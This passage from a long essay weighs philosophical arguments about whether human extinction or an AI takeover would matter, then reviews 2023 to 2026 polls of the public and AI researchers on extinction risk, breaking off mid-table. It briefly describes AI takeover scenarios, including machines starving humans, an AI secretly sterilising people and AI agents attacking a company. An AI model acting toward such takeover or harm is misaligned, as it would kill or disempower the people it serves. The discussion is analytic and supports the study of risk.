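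He supports the asymmetry with judgements that many people share. It seems wrong to create a child who is certain to suffer, but not wrong to decline to create a happy one. We feel sorry for people suffering in a distant country, but we do not grieve for the happy people who might have lived on an empty island.

These judgements have other explanations. Parents who create a miserable child give an actual person grounds for complaint, while people who have no children do not. It is also unclear why, on Benatar's view, the absence of pain can be good when nobody exists to feel relieved, but the absence of pleasure cannot be bad when nobody exists to miss it.

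A weaker and more popular asymmetry holds that miserable lives make the world worse, while happy lives are neutral. This also seems to favour extinction, because any long future will include some misery and happy lives apparently can't make up for it. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen draws on his own working paper, in which he denies that the asymmetry supports opposition to having children. The argument for extinction treats "neutral" as if it meant a value of zero. If neutrality is "greedy" in Broome's sense, happy lives can offset some of the badness of miserable ones, and a future that contains both need not be worse than an empty one.

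Negative utilitarianism is the view that we should minimise suffering and that no amount of happiness can make up for it. The philosopher R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that, on this view, a ruler who could kill everyone instantly and painlessly would have a duty to do so. Many people think this refutes the view. Some of its defenders only give suffering more weight than happiness, so enough happiness can still outweigh it.

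Even a strict negative utilitarian has little reason to be relaxed about an AI takeover. Killing humans would reduce total suffering only if the world that followed contained less of it, and nobody knows that it would. The AI systems might be able to suffer, and might spread in far greater numbers than humans ever would. Wild animals would presumably go on suffering unless the AI killed them too.

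The philosopher Todd May made a more hesitant case in *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*, a 2018 essay in *The New York Times*. He thinks extinction would be a tragedy, because humans bring reason, art and science into the world, but that it might also make the world better, because they cause animals so much suffering through factory farming and the destruction of habitats. He also treats preventing future humans from existing as different from asking people now alive to die, since living people have a great deal to lose.

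Whether an AI takeover would help animals depends on what the machines would do with the planet. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine an economy in which robots have replaced human workers, consumers and politicians. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, pollution increases because it doesn't harm the machines, and most of the remaining humans starve. This outcome would end factory farming, but it could also destroy the habitats May wants to protect.

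### What would be lost

Parfit gave the best-known argument that extinction would be far worse than the deaths it involved. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With about eight billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second only 80 million more. Parfit still thought the difference between the two wars much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors of the first war could rebuild. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may remain habitable for perhaps a billion more, so nearly all of human history could still lie ahead. *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism* (Schubert 2018) describes tests in which most people disagreed with Parfit about which difference is greater.

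The comparison shows how much is at stake if future people count, but it does not show that they do. Someone who agrees with Finneron-Burns can say that the second war is worse only because it kills 80 million more people.

Parfit's conclusion also doesn't depend on total happiness being what matters. In a paper abstract published by Queen's University, the philosopher Owen Clifton objects to utilitarians who explain the badness of extinction that way. A dystopia with enough people can contain more happiness than a utopia. For example, a trillion people with lives worth 1 each have twice the total happiness of ten billion people with lives worth 50 each, yet losing the utopia seems much worse. Parfit also mentioned another loss, the future progress of science, art and morality.

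Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, considers what extinction would mean to people who are already alive. By "afterlife" he means the survival of other people after we die. He asks us to imagine knowing that we will die of natural causes, but that thirty days later a meteor will destroy all human life. In another case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, humans have become infertile, so everyone can live out a normal life but no one else will be born.

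Scheffler predicts that we would react to either case with "profound dismay", according to the London Review of Books' *After the Meteor Strike*. Fear of death cannot explain the dismay in the infertility case, since nobody dies early. Many of our projects would no longer seem worth the trouble, most obviously long-term ones such as developing a cancer treatment that would take fifty years. Scheffler thinks the effect would spread much further, as in James's novel, where people lose interest even in food, sex and nature. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) connects this with his view that people in a tradition act as custodians of something they value and expect others to take over.

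The philosopher Harry Frankfurt replied that people would still value many things for their own sake, such as comfort and pleasure. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, likewise argues that value and meaning might survive in both cases. We already know that humanity will end one day, and people still learn the piano. Perhaps people would be upset mainly because the end was close.

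Scheffler's prediction about how people would feel may be exaggerated, but even a modest version of it challenges indifference, because it gives people alive now a reason to care about later generations that doesn't depend on any claim on behalf of people who may never be born. Finneron-Burns can accept that reason, since she counts psychological trauma as a harm, and Lenman gives a similar account of why people want successors. The argument is weaker against someone who has thought carefully about the infertility case and would not mind.

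Frick agrees with Finneron-Burns that preventing happy people from being born does not in itself make extinction wrong. But he argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that the appropriate response to something with final value is to sustain it. People who value a language for its own sake want it to stay in use, but they need not want as many speakers as possible. In the same way, on Frick's view, we can have a reason to keep humanity going without having a reason to create as many happy people as we can.

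This view may conflict with concern for future people. If humanity could survive only if every later generation were miserable, the value of humanity would be a reason to continue, but the welfare of those generations would be a reason to stop. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) argues that theories like Frick's cannot plausibly resolve such conflicts, and that this favours explaining why extinction is bad in terms of the welfare of future lives alone. But that explanation must reject the intuition of neutrality, which Frick wanted to respect.

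It is also unclear what has final value. In a later paper, *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns notes that philosophers use the word in many ways. If Frick means our biological species, only humans can sustain what he values, but if he means rational beings who carry on a certain culture, an AI successor might sustain it too.

### Childlessness and killing

Humanity dying out because people stop having children is very different from everyone alive being killed. In the first case, people live out their lives and the last generation dies of old age. If AI killed all eight billion people tomorrow, and they would otherwise have lived another forty years on average, they would lose about 320 billion years of life in total. Most arguments for indifference give no reason to discount that loss.

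| Argument | People freely stop having children | AI kills everyone alive |
|---|---|---|
| People who are never born have no complaint (Finneron-Burns) | Nobody does wrong | Wrong, because the victims have a complaint |
| The date of extinction does not matter impersonally (Lenman) | No worse for happening early | Still a disaster for the people who die |
| Coming into existence is always a harm (Benatar) | Good | Wrong, because living people have an interest in going on living |
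| Humans cause great suffering to animals (May) | Tragic but perhaps good | He gives no support to killing people |
| Only suffering counts (strict negative utilitarianism) | Good if total suffering falls | Good if total suffering falls |

David Benatar wants humanity to die out, but he thinks that a life not worth starting can still be worth continuing, and that death is usually another harm to the person who dies. Someone who accepts his views should therefore oppose a violent AI takeover.

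Negative utilitarianism still applies if humanity ends through killing rather than childlessness, although it needs the doubtful assumption that the takeover would reduce suffering overall. Another argument that still applies comes from the ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus, who held that death is nothing to us because we no longer exist when it comes. If he was right, a sudden and painless death harms nobody. Anyone who also thinks that people who are never born lose nothing can then conclude that instant, painless extinction would harm no one.

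The usual reply to Epicurus is that death is bad because it deprives us of the good life we would otherwise have had. His view would also mean that painlessly murdering someone in their sleep did the victim no harm, and very few people who say they are indifferent to extinction would accept that about a friend. The argument also requires the deaths to be painless and unexpected, and the starvation that Critch and Tsimerman describe would be neither.

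A takeover could also end humanity without killing anyone. Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates because killing is more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent. An AI might be such good company that people gradually stopped forming families. If they chose this freely and understood what was happening, the arguments for indifference would apply in full, and anyone who objected would need a view like Frick's or Parfit's. If the AI secretly sterilised everyone, the people who had wanted children would have a serious complaint even though nobody died early.

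### Fatalism

A fatalist might argue that worrying is pointless because companies and governments are racing to build powerful AI and one of them is bound to lose control of it. This resembles what ancient philosophers called the idle argument: if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, so calling one is pointless. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus answered that you may be fated both to call the doctor and to recover as a result. Similarly, even if the future is already settled, people's actions may help determine it.

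An outcome can be very likely without being inevitable. Critch and Tsimerman sort the ways in which everyone could die through AI into five kinds, depending on whether a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself or nobody intends to kill. If each kind had an independent 10 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 41 per cent. Ruling out one kind would lower that to about 34 per cent, which is still alarming, but the reduction would be well worth achieving.

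One person's share of such a change is small, but billions of people are at risk. If a thousand researchers together reduced the chance of everyone dying by one percentage point, each would on average have lowered it by one in 100,000. With eight billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving 80,000 lives in expectation. The next researcher to join might achieve much less than the average.

Extinction would be inevitable if its probability were 1 whatever anyone did. This could be the case if an AI had already gained control, intended to kill everyone and could no longer be stopped, or if one of the five kinds of disaster were certain, because ruling out the other four would then change only how people died. The race between companies does not show that either is true. Critch and Tsimerman say their scenarios are not inevitable, and they expect many possible solutions if people pay attention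 and cooperate.

The fatalist's case is strongest when preventing the disaster requires cooperation. If ten companies are racing and any one of them could cause the disaster, a single company that stops may achieve very little. But all ten together could prevent the disaster, so it is not inevitable for the group. A company that cannot reduce the risk much by stopping might still reduce it by supporting an agreement that binds the others.

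Even if an AI takeover were certain, that would not justify doing nothing. If people could delay it by ten years, billions would have ten more years of life under human control. People might also be able to affect whether humans survived under AI rule. A fatalist who thinks no effort is worthwhile has to believe that the date and manner of the takeover are also fixed.

### Putting other problems first

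People can consider AI a low priority without accepting any of these arguments about extinction. They may think money and attention would achieve more elsewhere. Some voters who think extinction fairly likely but rank AI low among political issues may hold this view.

As a made-up example, suppose a billion dollars would save 200,000 people from malaria. Spending it on AI safety would save as many lives in expectation if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by one in 40,000. This calculation counts only people alive today. If future generations also count, a much smaller reduction would be enough, so someone's view of future people can affect how they rank AI safety against other causes even if they are not indifferent to extinction.

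It is reasonable to doubt that a billion dollars would reduce the risk by even one in 40,000, because nobody has a reliable way to measure the effect. Anyone who doubts this should be willing to change their mind if researchers found a method of controlling AI that clearly worked and needed only money to develop. Someone who thinks extinction is no loss would have much less reason to care about such a discovery, although it might still save their life.

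## Polls: how many people hold each position

Most Americans now see at least some risk that AI will end humanity. About one in ten firmly reject the idea, and many others think the danger is small, distant or less pressing than other problems. Nobody knows how many people would accept being replaced by AI, or would not mind if humanity ended, because pollsters have hardly asked.

Pollsters also usually ask about extinction instead of takeover. Someone who expects AI to rule over living humans could therefore look unworried in most of the results below.

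### How many people are worried

In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 45 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Two months later, 27 per cent of registered voters polled by the magazine The Argument thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). In September, 63 per cent of Americans polled by the research firm Public First for Politico saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). At the end of that month, 73 per cent of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

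In the latest poll, conducted in Russia in November, Russian Field asked whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* ("Most Russians called the threat of losing control over AI real", 2026).

| Source | Date and sample | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 31 March to 2 April 2026; 1,099 US adult citizens | How concerned are you that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth? | Very 18%, somewhat 27%, not very 22%, not at all 16%, not sure 18% |
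| Jain, for The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026; 3,008 registered US voters | Is it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | Likely 27%, all other answers 73% |
| The Express Tribune, on the Politico poll | 13 to 15 September 2026; 2,064 US adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity? | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26%, all other answers 37% |
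| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026; US adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% |
| Komsomolskaya Pravda, on the Russian Field poll | 3 to 6 November 2026; 1,800 Russian adults | Are fears that AI may escape human control justified or exaggerated? | Definitely justified 18%, rather justified 41%, rather exaggerated 24%, definitely exaggerated 7%, unsure 10% |

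The American figures of 27, 63 and 73 per cent could all be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of every hundred Americans, 27 put the chance of extinction from AI above 50 per cent, 36 put it between 5 and 50, ten between 1 and 5, and 27 below 1. Suppose also that people call a chance above 50 per cent "likely" and one above 5 per cent at least a "moderate risk", and feel "concerned" about any chance above 1 per cent. Then 27 of the hundred would call extinction likely, 63 would call it at least a moderate risk, and 73 would be concerned.

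People do not use these words so consistently, though. In a poll that YouGov ran for Yahoo in 2025, 53 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to Android Central. This is almost twice The Argument's figure for what sounds like the same belief. Part of the gap may come from the words "somewhat likely", which someone could reasonably choose for a 20 per cent chance. In the Yahoo poll, 60 per cent also thought it likely that AI would help solve problems such as curing cancer, so at least 13 per cent must have thought both likely. The two answers are compatible, since AI could help cure cancer and later destroy humanity, but some respondents may call anything dramatic "somewhat likely".

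The share of people who say they are "concerned" varies nearly as much, from 45 per cent in YouGov's poll to 73 per cent in Quinnipiac's. YouGov let people answer that they were not sure, and 18 per cent did, whereas only about 2 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Leaving out those who were unsure or didn't answer, the figures are 54 and 74 per cent, so the gap shrinks from 28 points to 20. Quinnipiac's wording is also softer, because an AI that "could potentially threaten" survival might not end the human race. Quinnipiac's poll also came out six months after YouGov's, following a summer in which AI agents attacked a real company. Nobody can tell from these two polls how much of the remaining gap comes from the wording and how much from events.

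One test suggests that small changes of wording may have little effect. In 2023 YouGov worried that its question assumed AI could end humanity, and that an earlier question about pausing AI had made people think of it negatively. It changed both and asked again. The results were almost identical, with 18 per cent very concerned about AI ending humanity, 28 per cent somewhat concerned and 10 per cent who thought it impossible.

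Larger changes in wording can have odd effects. In early 2026, YouGov asked Americans whether they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41 per cent were. That is four points lower than the figure for AI, though it should be at least as high, because "a technology" includes both AI and nuclear weapons. The difference could be due to chance. But when YouGov (2025) asked for up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction, 55 per cent chose nuclear war, so many people evidently do not think of nuclear weapons when asked about technology.

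News reports can add to the confusion. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) presents an estimate of risk as fear. The 63% includes the 26% of respondents who chose "moderate". Someone who hoped AI would replace us could have seen a significant risk of it without fearing it.

Worry about human survival can be about people misusing AI rather than about a takeover. Quinnipiac asked which was the greater concern, people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. 52 per cent chose people, 33 per cent chose the agents, and 2 per cent volunteered that neither would happen. More than a third of Americans may still fear the agents, since a person can fear both. In September most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

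### Changes since 2023

YouGov has asked people several times how concerned they are about AI ending the human race. The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 46 per cent in the revised 2023 survey and had dropped to 36 per cent by late 2024, according to MarketingProfs. It was 37 per cent in March 2025 and 43 per cent in June (YouGov, 2025), and 45 per cent in spring 2026. The later surveys each had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of about four points, so chance is an unlikely explanation only for differences of more than about five points, such as the rise from 36 to 45 per cent.

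After three years of rapid progress in AI, concern had only returned to its 2023 level, so growing capability alone probably doesn't explain how worried the public is. Concern may depend as much on publicity as on what AI can do. In 2023, an open letter calling for a pause had put the danger in the news.

Concern has also become more politically divided. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61 per cent among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44 per cent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. President Trump has dismissed the warnings, which may have kept his supporters from becoming more worried, though the polls do not test this.

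The Politico poll shows a smaller divide. Seventy per cent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60 per cent of those who voted for Trump. In the breakdown in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 per cent of each group thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity. Most of the difference came from people who called the risk significant, who made up 26 per cent of Harris voters and 17 per cent of Trump voters.

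The closest comparison of opinion before and after the AI incidents of July 2026 uses a question about daily life. In March 2026, 55 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 11 points more than in April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September the figure was 53 per cent. The large rise therefore came before July, and the small drop afterwards is probably noise. But this question could easily miss a change in fears about survival, because someone could read about rogue AI agents, become much more afraid of a takeover, and still expect AI to be useful at work.

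The share of Americans who feel angry about AI also rose, from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). That period is too long to link the rise to July, and people may be angry about lost jobs or fake videos rather than a takeover.

The Russian poll is the only one here from outside the United States, and its question about human control is closer to the idea of a takeover than most. Older Russians were more worried, with 68 per cent of people over 60 calling the fears justified and 24 per cent calling them exaggerated, compared with 49 and 41 per cent of people under 30. In YouGov's August 2025 survey of American adults, by contrast, younger people were more likely to name AI among the most likely causes of human extinction, with 21 per cent of those under 30 doing so,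 compared with 11 per cent of those aged 65 or over. The questions differ too much to say whether young Americans worry more than young Russians.

### Disbelief and doubt about timing

The 16 per cent who told YouGov in 2026 that they were "not at all concerned" may include disbelievers, people who doubt the timing and people who would welcome a takeover. The 10 per cent who in 2023 called extinction from AI impossible are a better measure of firm disbelief, although some may have expected AI to take control and leave people alive.

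YouGov also asked in its 2026 survey whether AI will eventually become more intelligent than people. Ten per cent thought it already was, and 44 per cent thought it very or somewhat likely. Another 27 per cent thought it not very likely or not likely at all, and the rest were unsure. Because the question set no deadline, those 27 per cent doubted more than the timing. They doubted that anyone will ever build such AI, which is the first step in the argument for concern. The figure excludes people who expect very intelligent AI but think it will be harmless.

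The best evidence about people's reasons comes from a 2023 survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, which asked Americans whether they agreed with a statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The researchers sorted the explanations of the 31.2 per cent who disagreed by theme. The table shows four of the results, converted to shares of everyone surveyed.

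| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | Share of everyone | Nearest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 11% | Low priority |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | 7% | Disbelief |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | 7% | Doubt about timing |
| AI will be under our control | 8.8% | 3% | Disbelief |

If nobody gave both reasons, the two kinds of disbelief add up to about 10 per cent of everyone. That matches the share who told YouGov that extinction from AI was impossible. Because the two questions were rather different, the match makes one in ten more believable as a rough figure for firm disbelief in 2023.

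The other rows need more care, because the statement was about priorities and people were therefore prompted to talk about priorities. If the researchers had asked why extinction was unlikely, more people would presumably have given reasons to disbelieve in it. The reasons also overlap, since someone might put climate change first because they think AI is not dangerous yet. Only people who disagreed had to explain why, but someone could agree that the risk should be a global priority and still think it is a century away.

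Many more than 7 per cent of people may therefore have doubts about timing. In its 2026 survey, YouGov asked people how well AI performs various tasks compared with professionals, and then how well it will do so in ten years. Each person rated 15 of the tasks, chosen at random. The table combines the shares who answered "much better" and "somewhat better".

| Task | AI is better than professionals now | AI will be better in ten years |
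|---|---|---|
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 10% | 13% |

Americans as a group expect AI's abilities to change little over the next ten years. Only 28 per cent think AI will be better than professional scientists at research by then, two points more than think it already is. Yet 54 per cent think AI is already more intelligent than people or is likely to become so eventually. The simplest explanation is that many people expect very intelligent AI, but not soon. Some respondents may also have repeated their earlier ratings without thinking hard about the future. Either way, the low expectations fit Todd's finding that the public had forecast much slower progress than occurred.

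Anyone with this view should become more worried if AI clearly outperforms scientists in the next few years. That alone would not convince people who suspect the motives behind the warnings. In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26 per cent thought they say so to make their products seem more powerful or important. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Distrust does not always lead to disbelief, though, because people who think these leaders are dishonest may worry more about what the companies are building.

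### Whether voters care about extinction

According to the headline on Jain's article, a quarter of voters think AI could end humanity and do not care. These voters called extinction from AI likely but did not list AI among their two most important political issues. Overall, 27 per cent of voters called extinction likely and 6 per cent put AI in their top two.

| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
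|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI is likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Any other answer | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7 per cent of voters who expected AI to cause extinction ranked it among their top two issues, compared with 5 or 6 per cent of everyone else. Because the published figures are rounded, the true difference could be somewhat larger or zero. Believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have almost no effect on whether a voter treats it as a leading issue. This is more surprising than the headline result, and it has several possible explanations.

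Some of these voters may expect extinction only in the distant future, in which case they belong with those who doubt the timing. Others may be fatalists who see no point in voting on something nobody can stop. Some may think no candidate offers a solution, or may have more urgent worries, such as paying the rent. And some probably called extinction likely without meaning it very seriously, just as people can agree that an earthquake will one day destroy their city and never buy insurance. The words "don't care" would describe only those who think extinction would be no great loss, and the published results don't show how many such people there are.

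A limit of two issues also hides a good deal of concern, because people who are just as worried about AI may leave it out if something else worries them more. When YouGov asked about the causes of extinction and allowed three choices, only 12 per cent of Democrats chose AI, compared with 18 per cent of Republicans, although liberals had become the more worried group by the following year. Democrats may have chosen AI less often partly because 56 per cent of them chose climate change, compared with only 12 per cent of Republicans.

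Other polls suggest that many people would accept slower AI development to reduce the danger. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent support requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 9 per cent oppose it. On the pace of development, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent preferred a pause and 31 per cent preferred to continue. It is easy to say that somebody else should slow down, so these answers do not show how much people would give up themselves, but they do suggest that the public is not indifferent.

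Jain's own explanation does not support the headline either. He thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then move quickly. He compares this with abortion, where polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* did not show how badly the decision would hurt Republicans in 2022, because many people reacted only when it happened. Someone who didn't mind human extinction would have no reason to react this way to a serious AI accident.

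AI does rank high among Americans' fears when the list of fears is longer. Chapman University's April 2026 survey, reported in Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, included specific questions about AI for the first time. Corrupt officials came first, with 61.1 per cent afraid or very afraid, and a new world war came second, with 58 per cent. Harm from AI to the political process came third, with 51.9 per cent, just ahead of a loved one falling seriously ill, and harm from AI to the economy came seventh, with 49.7 per cent. A voter who ranks AI highly may be thinking of elections and livelihoods rather than extinction, which would help to explain why expecting extinction makes so little difference to the ranking.

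Jain's 25 per cent therefore seem more like a mix of people who give the risk low priority, doubt its timing, are fatalistic or are speaking loosely than people who are indifferent to extinction. The polls don't show how large each group is.

### Acceptance and indifference

The closest thing to a direct question about acceptance comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. In 2023, 10 per cent of respondents reportedly agreed with an item about a universe without humans. This doesn't establish support for AI successors, since a person might prefer a universe without humans because of what we do to animals, and want no machines in it either.

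Small percentages are also hard to trust on a subject this strange. When YouGov asked Americans about the most likely causes of human extinction, 3 per cent chose a zombie apocalypse, including 6 per cent of adults under 30, and 2 per cent chose an alien invasion. Some of these people were presumably joking or clicking at random, and some respondents would do the same when asked whether they support replacement by AI. True support of 3 per cent would therefore be hard to distinguish from no support.

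Other questions give an indirect idea of how many people might accept an AI successor under certain conditions. Many accepters would accept only a conscious successor. In YouGov's 2026 survey, 40 per cent thought that some AI systems were already conscious or would become conscious, 33 per cent thought they would not, and 27 per cent were unsure. When YouGov asked whether conscious AI should have any legal rights or protections, 14 per cent said yes, 55 per cent said no, and 30 per cent were not sure. Someone who would deny a conscious machine any legal protection is unlikely to want it to succeed humanity, so support for a conscious successor is probably rare, though the 30 per cent who were not sure could still decide either way.

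People who favour rights for conscious AI would still need a way to recognise it. Only 31 per cent thought humans would be able to tell if an AI became conscious, while 23 per cent thought it impossible and 46 per cent did not know.

A kind AI could rule without being conscious, but people would have to trust its judgement. Twenty-three per cent of Americans trust AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, and 64 per cent trust it not much or not at all. Trust is higher among young adults, at 38 per cent of those under 30 compared with 11 per cent of those aged 65 or over. Support for AI is much lower when the decisions involve deadly force. Three per cent would trust the US military's AI systems more than its leaders, 53 per cent would trust the leaders more, and 16 per cent would trust both equally. People who trust a chatbot's moral advice evidently do not necessarily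 want an AI in command, and accepting an AI ruler that nobody could dismiss would require far more trust than either.

Americans are more positive about creating AI in the first place. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 49.5 per cent disagreed that making AI would be wrong whatever its benefits, and 46.2 per cent disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create it. In addition, 35.6 per cent agreed that, given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create AI. These people want what AI could do for humans, which does not mean they would accept AI taking over.

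None of these polls measures indifference to human extinction. In YouGov's 2026 survey, 11 per cent described their feelings about advances in AI as "indifferent", but someone can be indifferent to those advances and still care whether humanity survives. The 16 per cent who were not at all concerned about AI ending humanity are a more useful guide, because anyone who thought extinction would be no loss should give that answer. The 2023 results suggest that disbelievers make up about ten of those 16 points, which leaves only about six for everyone else, including people who think the danger is distant and people who would welcome it. This rough calculation combines surveys taken three years apart and assumes that disbelievers mostly answered "not at all", but it suggests that outright indifference is uncommon.

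None of these polls included a question about whether a takeover would be acceptable if the AI were conscious or treated people well, and none distinguished a takeover that people survive from one that kills them. Pollsters also did not ask people who expect extinction whether anyone could prevent it, so the number of fatalists is unknown.

A few extra questions would fill much of this gap. Pollsters could ask everyone who is unconcerned to choose a reason: it will never happen, it is too far away, other problems come first, nothing can be done, or it would not be so bad. They could ask people who called extinction likely to choose from the same reasons for not ranking AI higher. They could also ask whether people would press the imaginary button that removes all risk of extinction, which would help distinguish those who give the risk low priority or think nothing can be done from those who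 want humanity replaced.

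## Experts: what they believe and what divides them

Surveys of AI researchers find both serious worry about the future of humanity and a good deal of disbelief, sometimes in the same person. They show much less about whether any researchers would welcome being replaced, because they include hardly any questions about it.

### The probabilities researchers give

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run the longest series of surveys of AI researchers, and its *FAQ* lists surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Nearly half of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before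 and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5 per cent and the mean as 16.2 per cent. Depending on the wording of the question, between 41.2 and 51.4 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that individual answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. The paper put the same question to 241 language models. Their answers are not independent evidence, because the models learned from human writing on the subject.

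Researchers were slightly more worried in the fourth survey, whose answers AI Impacts collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median estimate rose to 10 per cent and the mean to 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across all three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

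The doubling of the median overstates the change in opinion, because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers. Suppose that 51 out of a hundred researchers say 5 per cent or less and the other 49 say 10 per cent or more. The median is then 5. If two people move from 5 to 10, the median jumps to 10, although the other 98 have not changed their minds. The actual mean, which is less sensitive to such shifts, rose by only about two percentage points.

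AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses, and about 10 per cent replied. A commenter on an earlier AI Impacts survey, which had a 15 per cent response rate, objected that researchers who are not worried may never have opened it. The commenter acknowledged that AI Impacts had tried to limit this problem and had found no sign of it in the answers to individual questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says such surveys may instead attract too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. Portfolio adds that the 2024 survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues that AI Impacts samples.

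Nobody knows how these biases balance out, but many researchers would be worried even if the bias were strong. If the people who did not reply were half as likely as those who did to put the risk at 10 per cent or more, about 28 per cent of everyone invited would still put it that high.

The wording of a survey question may affect the answers as much as the choice of respondents does. The same researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but they did not give the same odds of every occupation being automated until 2098. A difference of a few percentage points in the estimated risk of extinction means very little when a change of wording can move a date by 56 years.

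People who work on the danger give much higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median probability of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

| Group | Date of answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | 10% | 18.3% |
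| Summit attendees, for the period before 2100 | February 2026 | 25% | 34% |

People who thought the risk was tiny had little reason to attend the summit, so its figures don't show what AI researchers in general believe. The same problem affects a series of video interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research conducted with current and former employees of leading AI companies. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Another, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and called this absurdly high. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade approached people through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not a representative sample.

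Experts can also expect AI disasters without expecting a takeover. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks and judged that 18 each had more than a 10 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. But a catastrophe meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a bad enough cyberattack could cause losses on that scale while leaving humans in charge. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development. A researcher might want this because of cyberattacks or unemployment, without considering a takeover.

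### Reasons for being unworried

These probabilities do not show why some experts are unworried, so other researchers have asked experts for their reasons.

In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts about the risk. Gates found that machine-learning researchers preferred to read technical, less philosophical material by others in their field. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, transcribed 42 of these interviews, in which Gates had asked experts to respond to the standard arguments for the danger. Field used the AI model Claude to extract the objections and turned the most common ones into nine statements.

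Field then emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Of these, 111 took part. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table shows how many people agreed with seven of the statements.

| Statement, in brief | Agreed | What agreement suggests |
|---|---|---|
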